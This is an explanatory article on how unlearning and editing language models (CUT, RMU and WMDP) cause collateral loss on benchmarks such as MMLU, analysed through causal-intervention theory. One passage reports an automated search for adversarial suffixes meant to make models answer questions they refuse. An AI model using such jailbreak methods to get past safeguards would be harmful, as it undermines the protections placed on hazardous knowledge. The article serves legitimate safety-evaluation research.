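# Fat-handed interventions: collateral loss when language models are unlearned or edited

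## Unlearning, editing and what benchmarks are meant to measure

Unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it loses a chosen body of knowledge. Developers may do this because privacy law requires them to remove someone's data, because a copyright holder complains, or because the model contains dangerous knowledge about making pathogens. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Yi-34B to unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity, then tested it on those hazards and on a broad range of school and professional subjects. Its accuracy fell close to the level of guessing on the hazardous biology questions, and from 72.9 to 69.0 percent on the broad test.

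The drop on the broad test could have several explanations. The test may include questions that draw on the deleted knowledge, in which case it partly measures the same deletion again. Hazardous and ordinary biology may rest on the same structure inside the model, so that no one could remove one without damaging the other. Or the procedure may have done unrelated damage, such as making the model slightly worse at reading multiple-choice questions. The figure of 69.0 percent is consistent with all three. Collateral loss means a decline in an ability that the unlearning did not target, so whether the 3.9-point drop counts as collateral loss depends on which explanation is correct.

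### How a model loses knowledge

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. It makes each prediction by passing the input through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the output of the layer below. The weights are the billions of numbers that govern this arithmetic. Training sets them, and they don't change with the input. The activations are the numbers each layer outputs for a particular input. Fine-tuning is a further round of training on a finished model. A program scores the model's behaviour with a formula called a loss, then adjusts the weights slightly to lower that score.

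No part of a language model's weights is labelled "virology", so researchers can't simply delete that knowledge. The clean solution would be to retrain the model from scratch without the unwanted texts. In their survey *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) rule this out in most cases because it takes too much computation. The alternative is to alter the trained model so that it approximates the retrained one, and researchers usually collect two sets of texts to do this. The forget set contains the texts whose knowledge should be removed, and the retain set contains texts on which the model should behave as before.

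The crudest method is to run training backwards. Ordinary training lowers the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the token that actually comes next. Gradient ascent raises this loss on the forget set, so the model grows worse at predicting those texts. Nothing in the formula mentions anything worth sparing, and Lizzo and Heck note that the method is unstable in large models and often degrades unrelated abilities.

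Li and colleagues used a more careful procedure, which they call CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning). They give the original model two short prompts, one telling it that it is a novice at a topic such as bioterrorism and one telling it that it is an expert. Subtracting the expert activations from the novice ones yields a direction $h$, which they take to represent the absence of that knowledge. Then they fine-tune a copy of the model, keeping the original frozen beside it for comparison, to lower

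$$\mathbb{E}_{x_f}\lVert M_{\text{new}}(x_f) - (M_{\text{old}}(x_f) + c\,h)\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\lVert M_{\text{new}}(x_r) - M_{\text{old}}(x_r)\rVert^2$$

$M(x)$ is the model's activations at one chosen layer, $x_f$ is a text from the forget set, and $x_r$ is a text from the retain set. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text toward those of a novice, and $c$ controls how far. The second term penalises any change in the activations on harmless text, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that penalty.

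CUT's effects depend heavily on which texts are in the forget and retain sets. For biology, the forget set consisted of the PubMed papers that the question writers had drawn on. Li and colleagues had also assembled harmless biology and computing texts to retain, but found that CUT worked better when the retain set was very unlike the forget set, since similar text let the model relearn what it had just lost. They therefore used Wikitext, a collection of encyclopedia text. As a result, the penalty protects knowledge of harmless virology only to the extent that keeping the model stable on encyclopedia text also keeps it stable on virology.

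Some systems called unlearning leave the model's weights unchanged. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, generate written refusal rules from the forget set and apply them when a question arrives. Their filter refused more than 93 percent of the hazardous questions and fewer than 4 percent of the broad ones. That may be all a developer needs, but it is not much use as an experiment on the model's internals, because the knowledge is still there. Pan and Wang argue that methods that do change the weights often suppress a behaviour without removing the underlying knowledge, so later training can bring it back.

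Editing is similar to unlearning but smaller in scale. An editor changes a trained model's weights so that it states a chosen fact differently, for instance that the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome. Editing replaces knowledge, whereas unlearning removes it, and an edit usually targets one fact rather than a whole field. Both raise the same concern about effects on related knowledge. The Eiffel Tower edit should not change where the model places the Louvre, but it probably should change which city the model recommends visiting to see the tower. Pan and Wang observe that knowledge marked for removal is rarely isolated. In their example, a fictitious author's name cannot be removed without also removing the author's birthplace, parents and books. Entanglement is the degree to which targeted and untargeted knowledge share structure in the model, so that changing one changes the other.

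### What the tests contain

The broad test in the opening example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) had students gather 15,908 four-option questions from free online sources, including practice material for the American medical licensing exam and for graduate admissions. The test set has 14,079 of these questions, in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. The scorer counts whichever letter (A, B, C or D) the model gives the highest probability as the model's answer, so the model does not have to write anything.

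With four options, blind guessing gets 25 percent on average. If a model knows the answer to a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, its expected score is $s = k + (1-k)/4$, so a score of 70 percent corresponds to knowing 60 percent of the answers. This is too simple, since a model can often rule out one or two options without knowing the right one. By this estimate, though, each point above 25 corresponds to knowing the answers to about 1.3 percent of the questions, so the 3.9 points that Yi-34B lost would come to 5.2 percent of the questions.

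MMLU is used as a test of general knowledge, but its 57 subjects include virology and computer security, as Li and colleagues point out, so it overlaps with the knowledge they set out to delete. The overall score can also hide a large loss in a single subject. The smallest subjects have about 100 test questions each, so if every question counts equally, a model could go from perfect to guessing on one of them and the total would fall by only roughly half a percentage point.

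The target for unlearning comes from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which has 4,157 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry in the version of the paper that introduces CUT. The benchmark is a proxy because publishing real weapons knowledge would defeat its purpose. The question writers instead asked about precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge, and experts removed anything too sensitive. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need, but one with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to put the pieces together in the right order.

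MT-Bench tests conversation and instruction-following in ways that multiple-choice benchmarks can't. It was introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) and has 80 open-ended questions with follow-ups. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Another language model grades the responses. In *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing safety methods in fine-tuning, this judge rates each response from 1 to 10, and the final score is the average.

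Unlearning researchers use MT-Bench to check that a model can still hold a conversation, but its eight categories also include mathematics, coding and two kinds of factual knowledge. GPT-4, as the judge, agreed with human raters more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as humans agree with each other. But when Zheng and colleagues padded answers with a reworded copy of a list they already contained, two of the three judge models tested rated the padded answers higher in 91 percent of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9 percent. A small change in an MT-Bench score could therefore reflect a change in the length of the answers rather than their quality.

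### From scores to constructs

"Biology knowledge" is a construct, the ability or attribute that a test is meant to measure. Psychologists have debated for decades how to infer such constructs from test scores, and Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, think machine learning should borrow from their work. They see benchmarks as measuring instruments much like psychological tests, with models as the test-takers. Under suitable sampling conditions, a score supports a modest inference about how the model would do on further questions from the same source. Any larger claim, such as one about general ability, needs additional assumptions, which the person making the claim should state and support with evidence.

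The classic treatment is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which deals with attributes like anxiety that have no perfect measure. It argues that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, an interlocking system of laws that relate constructs to one another and to things people can observe. At least some of these laws must involve something observable for the construct to have scientific standing.

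They illustrate the procedure with an imaginary test X. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam, so X could measure either proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Only the anxiety interpretation predicts this pattern. By the same logic, two very different tests measure the same thing if their places in the network tie them to the same construct.

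The evidence for WMDP as a proxy comes from 122 biosecurity questions that Li and colleagues held back because they were too sensitive to publish. Their models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for the private ones, but weaker evidence about what either set measures. Both sets are multiple-choice questions from the same project, so anything that affects how models answer questions in that format would affect scores on both.

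A more general weakness of correlation is that scores on two tests can rise together even when the tests measure different things, and language models are an extreme case. Hendrycks and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Accuracy was higher in the larger model both in the humanities (40.8 percent, against 27.1 in the smaller) and in science and mathematics (36.7 percent, against 24.3). The larger model is better at nearly everything, so the joint rise does not show that a humanities test measures knowledge of science.

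In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose a simpler alternative to the correlational approach. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. This definition leaves out the attribute's relations to other attributes, and they think validation research should study the process by which the attribute affects the scores. Some researchers doubt that language models meet the first condition. Freiesleben and Zezulka see no need to choose between this causal account and one built on arguments for particular score interpretations, because the first defines validity and the second explains how anyone could come to know about it.

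### Deletion as an experiment

If validity is a matter of causes, the natural way to test it is by intervention, which means changing one variable from outside to see what else changes. Psychologists have rarely been able to do this. The closest example in Cronbach and Meehl's article is a finding by the psychologist Porteus that patients who had undergone brain operations did worse on his maze test but not on conventional verbal tests. He argued from this that the maze was the better measure of planfulness. The argument is ingenious but shaky, because the tissue a surgeon removes may also support abilities other than planfulness.

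Language models seem to allow a much better version of the experiment. A researcher can copy a model, delete hazardous biology knowledge from the copy and give both models the same tests. The two models have the same size, architecture and original training data, which avoids the problem with the two GPT-3s. Any difference in their scores must therefore come from the deletion.

If deleting knowledge lowers both the WMDP score and the MMLU score, people would like to conclude that *these tests share a construct*, meaning that the deleted knowledge was a cause of both scores. If only the WMDP score falls, they would like to conclude that *these tests measure separate constructs*, or at least that the deleted knowledge plays no part in the MMLU score. Zheng and colleagues had already found a split of the second kind without deleting anything. They found that fine-tuning a model into a chat assistant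 makes people like its answers far more but barely changes its MMLU score, and they took this to mean that the usual benchmarks miss something users care about.

Li and colleagues wanted a model that is safer to release, and they did not design their experiments to settle questions about constructs. Their finding that WMDP scores fell while MMLU scores mostly held supports the conclusion that hazardous knowledge is separate from general knowledge only if the deletion affected the scores solely through the deleted knowledge. An intervention is called fat-handed if it also affects the outcome by a route that bypasses its target. CUT may be fat-handed, since it adjusts the weights of three whole layers.

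## Surgical and fat-handed interventions

Whether CUT is fat-handed depends on what causes the MMLU score and which of those causes the procedure changes. Statisticians and philosophers represent such questions with a causal graph, in which arrows between variables run from each direct cause to its effect. *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies* (Scheines, 2005) gives a simple example: exposure → infection → symptoms. Exposure has no direct arrow to symptoms because it causes them only through infection. Among infected people, then, knowing who was exposed doesn't help predict who has symptoms.

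Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are in the graph. Leaving infection out of this graph would make exposure a direct cause of symptoms, though the disease is the same. The graph must also include every common cause of any two of its variables, even if nobody can measure it.

### Pearl's surgery

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gives each variable in the graph an equation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses atmospheric pressure as an example, since it affects both a barometer's reading and the chance of a storm. With $A$ for the pressure, $B$ for the barometer and $S$ for the storm, the equations are

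$$A = U_A, \qquad B = f(A, U_B), \qquad S = g(A, U_S)$$

where the $U$ terms stand for everything the graph omits. An intervention on the barometer replaces the middle equation with $B = b_0$ and leaves the other two alone, as if someone had grabbed the needle and held it at "low". Pearl calls this surgical. The storm's equation doesn't contain $B$, so holding the needle has no effect on the weather.

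A low reading is therefore evidence of a storm when it is observed but not when it is forced. For an observed reading, $\Pr(S \mid B = b_0)$ differs from $\Pr(S)$. Pearl writes $do(B = b_0)$ for the forced reading, and $\Pr(S \mid do(B = b_0))$ equals $\Pr(S)$. This assumes that one can replace any equation without disturbing the others.

For the neurons of a network, that assumption is true by construction. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a small network in Pearl's terms, with each layer's activations as a function of those in the layer below. Setting a neuron to zero replaces one equation, which a programmer can do exactly. But none of these equations defines a variable for "knowledge of hazardous biology". Individual neurons often encode several properties or concepts at once, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes, so an intervention that is surgical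 for a neuron can still be fat-handed for the knowledge. CUT is not surgical even for neurons, since it changes a very large number of these equations together.

### Woodward's four conditions

The philosopher James Woodward, partly in work with Christopher Hitchcock, defines an intervention on a variable $X$ with respect to a particular outcome $Y$. His definition has four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy labels M1 to M4. For unlearning, let $I$ be the act of running the procedure, $X$ the model's knowledge of hazardous biology, and $Y$ its score on MMLU.

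M1 requires $I$ to be the only cause of $X$, so the intervention has to cut $X$ off from its earlier causes. Unlearning probably seldom does this, because what a model knows about pathogens afterwards still depends on what it learned in training. Pan and Wang's complaint that many methods suppress a behaviour without removing the knowledge amounts to saying that M1 fails. A WMDP score close to 25 percent doesn't settle whether the knowledge is gone, since a model that still has it but no longer uses it would score as low as one that has lost it.

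M2 forbids $I$ from causing $Y$ by a route that does not go through $X$. The encyclopedia's example is a placebo effect. An experimenter gives patients a drug that does nothing, but they recover faster because the act of treating them helps. Taking the drug is correlated with recovery but does not cause it. Fine-tuning could similarly make a model worse at choosing a letter from A to D, which would lower its MMLU score even if no question on the test drew on hazardous biology.

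Under M3, nothing that affects $Y$ by a route around $X$ may also cause $I$. An experimenter who checks the atmospheric pressure before deciding where to set the barometer needle breaks this rule, and the needle will still predict storms. A laboratory would also break it by unlearning many models and, for each one, increasing the strength of the procedure until the MMLU score starts to fall. Robust models would get the strongest treatment, so the models that lost the most hazardous knowledge might also have the best MMLU scores, for reasons unrelated to that knowledge. Scheines calls this problem treatment bias. M3 is the easiest of the four conditions to meet, since a researcher only has to fix the settings before looking at any scores.

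M4 requires the intervention to leave all other causes of $Y$ unchanged, except those on the path from $I$ through $X$ to $Y$. Ordinary biology knowledge surely helps a model with MMLU, so unlearning violates M4 if it damages that knowledge directly. But suppose a model answers questions about vaccines partly by drawing on what it knows about dangerous viruses. Deleting its knowledge of those viruses will make it worse on vaccines, and that decline is a real effect of $X$. M4 allows other abilities to decline as long as the reduction in $X$ is what causes the decline.

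Woodward defines interventions with respect to an outcome, so the same unlearning run can be surgical for one test and fat-handed for another. For example, damage to a model's coding ability violates M4 for MMLU, which includes computer science questions, but not for a French history test, as long as the model doesn't use its coding ability to answer the questions.

For some causes, there may be no possible intervention that meets these conditions. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but moving the moon would probably require another massive object, which would also pull on the oceans. Woodward thinks the causal claim still holds, because Newtonian theory lets us calculate what the tides would do if the moon's pull changed and nothing else did. We have no comparable theory of trained language models, so we can't calculate how a surgical deletion would have changed a model's MMLU score.

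Friend (2024) thinks Woodward's standard is too strict, because some interventions that scientists would want to use as tests also affect variables off the path from $X$ to $Y$. His modified theory allows these interventions by permitting what he calls "soft control". If he's right, failing M4 does not by itself disqualify an unlearning experiment, but the researcher would still need to separate the effect of the deleted knowledge from the effect of everything else that changed.

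### Soft interventions and confounding

An intervention that breaks only M1 is soft, which is a different fault from being fat-handed. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference* (2007), define the difference between hard and soft by what happens to the probability distribution of $X$. Before anyone intervenes, this distribution depends on the direct causes of $X$, its parents in the graph. The intervention changes it as follows:

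$$\text{hard: } \Pr(X \mid \text{parents}(X)) \to \Pr(X \mid I)$$

$$\text{soft: } \Pr(X \mid \text{parents}(X)) \to \Pr(X \mid \text{parents}(X), I)$$

Their example is a study of whether income affects health. Assigning people incomes at random would be a hard intervention, but it would be extremely expensive and unethical. Adding $10,000 a year to people's existing incomes would be a soft intervention. Their social and economic background would still influence both their income and their health, so people with higher incomes might be healthier for reasons unrelated to money.

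That last problem, confounding, occurs when $X$ and $Y$ have a common cause that exists whether or not anyone runs an experiment. With a fat-handed intervention, the experiment itself is the common cause. A hard intervention removes confounding by cutting every old arrow into $X$, but it does not prevent its own side effects. Eberhardt and Scheines exclude such side effects from both of their definitions by requiring the intervention to be a direct cause of $X$ and only $X$. They warn in a footnote that their results do not hold in general for "fat-hand" interventions, which change two variables in a correlated way.

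They also note that Pearl uses "surgical" for hard interventions, which can cause confusion because control over $X$ and freedom from side effects are independent. The extra $10,000 is a soft intervention, but it is surgical in the sense that matters for unlearning if it affects health only through income. In a drug trial without a placebo group, the intervention is hard because a coin toss completely decides who takes the drug, but it is not surgical because the patients know they are receiving treatment and may recover for that reason.

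Unlearning is usually a soft intervention, for the reasons given under M1. Softness is less of a problem here than in a study of income, because an unlearned copy has the same background as the original model. But it makes a null result hard to interpret. If a model needs only a little of its knowledge of viruses to answer MMLU's virology questions, deleting half of that knowledge might not change the score.

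### Two forms of fat-handedness

The phrase "fat-handed" comes from the image of a hand too large for the job. The typical case in Eaton and Murphy's *Exact Bayesian structure learning from uncertain interventions* (2007) is a chemical that affects several molecules in a cell, often in unknown ways. Eaton and Murphy show that one can sometimes infer from data which variables the chemical affected.

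Scheines distinguishes two cases. In the first, the intervention directly causes changes in both $X$ and $Y$. The two will then change together whether or not $X$ affects $Y$, which he calls "fatal to causal inference". In the second, the intervention changes another variable $Z$ that affects $Y$. A researcher can still test whether $X$ affects $Y$ by conditioning on $Z$, which means checking whether $X$ and $Y$ are still associated among cases with the same $Z$.

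The distinction between these two kinds of damage depends partly on what we know. An arrow from $I$ straight to $Y$ only means that no variable in the graph lies between them. Suppose unlearning lowers MMLU scores by making a model worse at multiple-choice questions. If nobody has thought of this or measured it, the damage is of the fatal kind. Once someone adds skill at multiple-choice questions to the graph and measures it, conditioning can handle the same damage.

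So researchers have to measure $Z$ accurately. $Z$ must also share no hidden cause with $Y$, or conditioning on $Z$ will introduce a new error while removing the original one.

### A worked example

Let $X$ be a model's knowledge of hazardous biology, $Z$ its knowledge of ordinary biology and $Y$ its score on a broad test, all in points, and suppose that

$$Y = 0.1X + 0.8Z$$

In an invented example, an unlearning procedure lowers $X$ by the intended 30 points but also directly lowers $Z$ by 10. The broad score falls by $0.1 \times 30 + 0.8 \times 10 = 11$ points. A researcher who measured only $X$ and $Y$ would divide 11 by 30 and conclude that losing one point of hazardous knowledge lowers the broad score by 0.37 points. The true figure is 0.1, and the estimate is too high because 8 of the 11 points lost came from the damage to $Z$.

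Dividing one change by the other is a respectable method. If an intervention changes $X$ with strength $\alpha$, and $X$ changes $Y$ with strength $\beta$, then the effect of the intervention on $Y$ is $\alpha\beta$, and dividing by $\alpha$ gives $\beta$. Scheines points out that in a linear system this works even when the intervention is soft and a hidden confounder affects both $X$ and $Y$. It fails here because the procedure has another way to reach $Y$. If it changes $Z$ with strength $\gamma$, and $Z$ changes $Y$ with strength $\delta$, the ratio becomes

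$$\frac{\alpha\beta + \gamma\delta}{\alpha} = \beta + \delta\,\frac{\gamma}{\alpha}$$

which in the example is $0.1 + 0.8 \times \tfrac{10}{30} \approx 0.37$. The error grows with the size of the side effect relative to the intended effect, so a procedure that barely affects its target while damaging everything around it gives the worst estimate. The error can also run the other way. If fine-tuning happened to raise $Z$ by 3.75 points, the loss of 3 points through $X$ and the gain of 3 through $Z$ would cancel. The broad score would not move, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that hazardous knowledge plays no part in it.

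Measuring $Z$ makes a correction possible, but the researcher needs at least two runs that damage $X$ and $Z$ in different proportions. The first run gives only the equation $30\beta + 10\delta = 11$, which holds for the true values, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.8$, but also for $\beta = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.2$. If a second run lowered $X$ by 30 and $Z$ by only 2, the broad score would fall by 4.6, and only the true values would fit both results. Repeating the first run at half strength would not help if it halved every loss, because it would give the same equation divided by two.

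Hidden causes become a problem when researchers compare different models. Suppose the models vary in an unmeasured skill at multiple-choice questions, and each point of this skill adds one point to the measured $Z$ and, separately, half a point to the broad score $Y$. A researcher compares unlearned models with intact ones that have the same $Z$. Unlearning removed 10 points of $Z$, so the unlearned models that still match must have 10 extra points of multiple-choice skill, which add 5 points to $Y$. Losing hazardous knowledge subtracts 3, so the unlearned models score 2 points higher, and unlearning wrongly appears to have improved their general knowledge. Comparing each model only with its own intact copy avoids this mistake, since both start with the same skill. If unlearning also changes that skill, however, researchers have to find and measure this additional route to $Y$.

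The example also assumes that the procedure damaged $Z$ directly. Suppose instead that ordinary biology knowledge fell by 10 points *because* hazardous knowledge fell by 30, since the model had been using the hazardous knowledge to support the ordinary knowledge. The intervention would then be surgical. The correct total effect of $X$ on $Y$ would be 0.37, of which only 0.1 does not pass through $Z$, so conditioning on $Z$ would discard most of a real effect. The three measured changes (30, 10 and 11 points) are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them which is true.

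Both stories also treat $X$ and $Z$ as separate variables. When one variable is part of another, an intervention on the part necessarily changes the whole. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) uses fat-handedness to make sense of such cases.

### Eronen's argument, for people and for models

Psychologists may face the problem in most of their experiments. In *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions* (2020), the philosopher Markus Eronen distinguishes research on causes outside the mind from research on causes inside it. A school can change how much feedback its students get, but testing whether negative thoughts cause anxiety is much harder, because the experimenter has to change the thoughts without changing anything else that affects anxiety. Whatever a therapist says to reduce someone's negative thoughts is likely to affect their mood and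 expectations as well. Clinical researchers who cite Eronen give the example of insomnia therapy, which typically restricts patients' time asleep and also tries to change their thinking.

Eronen concludes that psychological interventions are typically both fat-handed and soft. An earlier conference version with the same title (Eronen, 2018) claimed that there were no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from such interventions. The later article claims only that nobody knows how much support they give to those conclusions. This weaker claim is better, since conditioning on a measured $Z$ is a limited tool for drawing them.

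He adds that psychologists can rarely tell how fat-handed an intervention was, because they would have to measure all the other mental states it might have changed, and their measures are poor. Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, gives one reason the measures are poor. He argues that many psychological concepts are too ill-defined to meet even a weak version of the causal condition that Borsboom and colleagues set for a valid test. For instance, "impaired concentration" seems to cover going blank, having intrusive thoughts and drifting off topic. These probably have different causes and effects, so a questionnaire on concentration has no single thing to measure.

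The claim that interventions are usually fat-handed probably holds for language models too, but for a different reason. A therapist has no direct access to a patient's thoughts, while a researcher can directly change any weight in a model but can't pick out the weights that hold one body of knowledge and nothing else. Even a precise change can have side effects in later layers. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that a wide range of methods for altering activations often push them outside the range the network normally produces. This is sometimes harmless, but sometimes the later layers respond to the unusual activations in ways that misrepresent how the network normally works.

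The claim that nobody can tell how far an intervention was fat-handed is much weaker when applied to models. Psychologists can't keep an untreated duplicate of a patient, and a person who takes a test twice may remember the questions, but neither problem applies to a model. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, the network's activations and output are fully determined by the input and the intervention, so any difference between runs with and without the intervention on the same input is due to the intervention, not chance. Real systems often add randomness when they choose words, and fine-tuning usually involves some too, but a researcher can fix the random choices or repeat the procedure to see how much the randomness matters. Eronen also worries that psychologists usually establish causes in groups, which doesn't show that the same causes operate in any one person. A researcher who copies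 a model can avoid this problem by studying the individual model directly.

Copying a model also makes it practical to look for unexpected damage. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) presents a program that compares a model before and after a change, then proposes and tests hypotheses about how its behaviour differs. One case study compares Llama2-7B with a version from which other researchers had tried to remove knowledge of Harry Potter while changing as little else as possible. Such a search can find a $Z$ that no one had thought to measure, but only if the damage shows in the model's responses to the prompts used.

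Researchers can also look inside the model with a probe, a small program trained to read some property from the model's activations, as *Representation in large language models* suggests. If a probe for ordinary biology still works after an intervention on hazardous biology, that is some evidence that the intervention left the ordinary knowledge in place. The paper notes that the same difficulty arises in neuroscience, where researchers who stimulate the brain with magnetic pulses argue about what exactly they have changed.

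None of this solves Eronen's measurement problem, because the variables in the graph are constructs and the researcher has only scores, behaviour and activations. Li and colleagues could run Yi-34B and its unlearned copy on the same MMLU questions and find exactly which answers had changed, but they would still have to decide what loss of knowledge, if any, explained a wrong answer about viruses. A researcher can therefore learn in detail how much an intervention changed a model's behaviour, but judging how fat-handed it was depends on what the tests measure.

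## Collateral loss after unlearning hazardous knowledge

The WMDP study supplied the first widely used figures for collateral loss, and papers published in 2026 still take their baselines from it. The figures exist in two versions. Li and colleagues first released the paper with an unlearning method called CUT and a benchmark of 4,157 questions. They later reduced the benchmark to 3,668 questions and replaced CUT with a simpler method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). Even before unlearning, the models score slightly differently in the two versions, so it would be a mistake to subtract a score in one from a score in the other.

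### How CUT and RMU work

CUT pushes the activations on hazardous text along the novice-minus-expert direction $h$ and holds those on Wikitext in place. It changes weights only in the layer where it measures the activations and the two layers below it.

All the layers above keep their old weights, so the part of the model that turns activations into an answer is unchanged. Unlearning changes the input that this part receives when the text is about pathogens or hacking.

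Li and colleagues originally thought that CUT worked by moving the model toward a novice's state. When they tested the parts of the method separately, they found that the direction of the push made no difference. CUT worked because it made the activations on hazardous text much larger, which seems to leave later layers unable to process them. RMU therefore drops the novice and expert prompts and lowers

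$$\mathbb{E}_{x_f}\lVert M_{\text{new}}(x_f) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\lVert M_{\text{new}}(x_r) - M_{\text{old}}(x_r)\rVert^2$$

where $u$ is a random direction of length 1, drawn once and then fixed. The second term is the same as in CUT. For Yi-34B the chosen layer was the 15th, with $c = 300$ and $\alpha = 350$. For Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, it was the 7th, with $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$. To remove two fields at once, the program alternates between them, with one update on biology and the next on cybersecurity.

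If CUT had turned the model into a novice, an experimenter could describe it as lowering the variable $X$, hazardous knowledge. Making the model unable to process text about viruses is a different intervention, and it could lower a test score whether or not the knowledge is gone. The treated models do behave more like broken models than models that only lack knowledge. Li and colleagues used an automated search for nonsense suffixes that make a model answer questions it would normally refuse. Within 50 steps of the search, the original Yi-34B began a fluent answer about influenza. After 2,500 steps, the RMU version produced only repetitions of "A" and "More".

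The direction in which RMU pushes a model's activations can still affect other behaviour. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes replacing RMU's random vector with one representing truth in Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B. The models still unlearned, and also did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. So two RMU runs with equivalent WMDP scores may differ on an ability that nobody meant to change, and the side effect can be a gain.

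### The first results

These are the scores for Zephyr-7B in the version of the paper that introduces CUT. All except MT-Bench are percentages.

| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5 | 7.33 | 65.5 | 42.9 |
| CUT | 57.0 | 7.20 | 29.3 | 24.9 |
| LLMU | 45.2 | 1.00 | 59.5 | 38.2 |
| SCRUB | 53.7 | 7.09 | 45.2 | 38.4 |
| SSD | 41.5 | 5.48 | 55.2 | 34.0 |

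CUT brought both hazardous scores close to guessing and lowered MMLU by 1.5 points. LLMU combines gradient ascent with terms that train the model to give random replies to forget-set text and to keep its behaviour on normal text. It lost more than twice as much on MMLU as on hazardous biology and received the lowest possible MT-Bench score. SCRUB trains a copy to disagree with the original model on the forget set and agree with it on the retain set. SSD shrinks the weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set.

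The table may exaggerate the gap between CUT and the other methods. Li and colleagues adapted SCRUB and SSD from image classifiers to language models. SCRUB was already known to do badly without most of the training samples relevant to the removal, which nobody could have supplied here. They also ran LLMU for a fixed number of steps instead of stopping once the forget loss reached a maximum, which might well have made a runaway process worse. However, they did search over several settings for each method. The SCRUB row is the hardest to trust because its MT-Bench score changed from 7.09 in this version, which would indicate a usable assistant, to 1.43 in the revised one, which would not.

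Under CUT, Yi-34B, the larger model from the opening example, lost 3.9 points of general knowledge, while Zephyr-7B lost 1.5. The revised paper reports smaller losses under RMU. On MMLU, Yi-34B fell from 72.6 to 70.6, Zephyr-7B from 58.1 to 57.1, and Mixtral-8x7B, a third open model, from 68.2 to 67.1. Accuracy on hazardous biology questions was between 30.7 and 34.0 percent in all three models after unlearning, and no MT-Bench score fell by more than 0.23.

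### Where the losses fall

Li and colleagues also report four MMLU subjects separately, two of them close to the forget set and two a little further away. These are the RMU figures, before and after unlearning:

| Subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
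| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

CUT produced the same pattern in Zephyr-7B. Virology fell from 52.4 to 22.9 and computer security from 63 to 50, while college biology fell only from 65.3 to 64.6, a difference of one question out of 144. Two of the three models scored near chance in virology under RMU, as did Zephyr-7B under CUT. The questions covered introductory virology, which Li and colleagues wanted the models to retain. They say the method unlearns too much and attribute this to using Wikitext as the retain set.

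Virology and computer security don't account for the whole decline in MMLU. They have 166 and 100 questions in a test set of about 14,000. If every question counts equally, the RMU losses in these two subjects account for about 0.7 of the 2.0 points Yi-34B lost overall, and for between a third and a half of the total loss in the other two models. Even if CUT had taken Yi-34B from perfect scores to guessing in both subjects, MMLU would have fallen by only 1.4 points, so at least 2.5 points of the 3.9-point drop in the opening example must have come from other subjects. Some of those may be closely related, since MMLU also covers medicine and genetics, but the published subject scores don't show how much of the drop came from them.

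The chemistry questions in WMDP are a useful control. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they doubted that the safety gain was worth the loss of general ability. These questions share a source and format with the others, so any general damage to a model's ability to answer such questions should lower its chemistry score. Under RMU, Zephyr-7B scored 45.8 percent on chemistry both before and after. Yi-34B fell from 58.6 to 55.4 and Mixtral-8x7B from 55.2 to 54.7. SSD lowered Zephyr-7B's score to 33.8. The RMU results are good evidence that the method did little general harm to multiple-choice skill, at least in Zephyr-7B, and that the collapse in virology has to do with the topic.

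This loss doesn't show that ordinary virology depends on hazardous virology. The model may have been using its hazardous knowledge to answer the easier questions, or RMU may have trained the lower layers to respond to anything that looks like virology with enormous activations. In the second case, the model would get questions wrong even though it still has the answers, and RMU would be fat-handed for the virology test.

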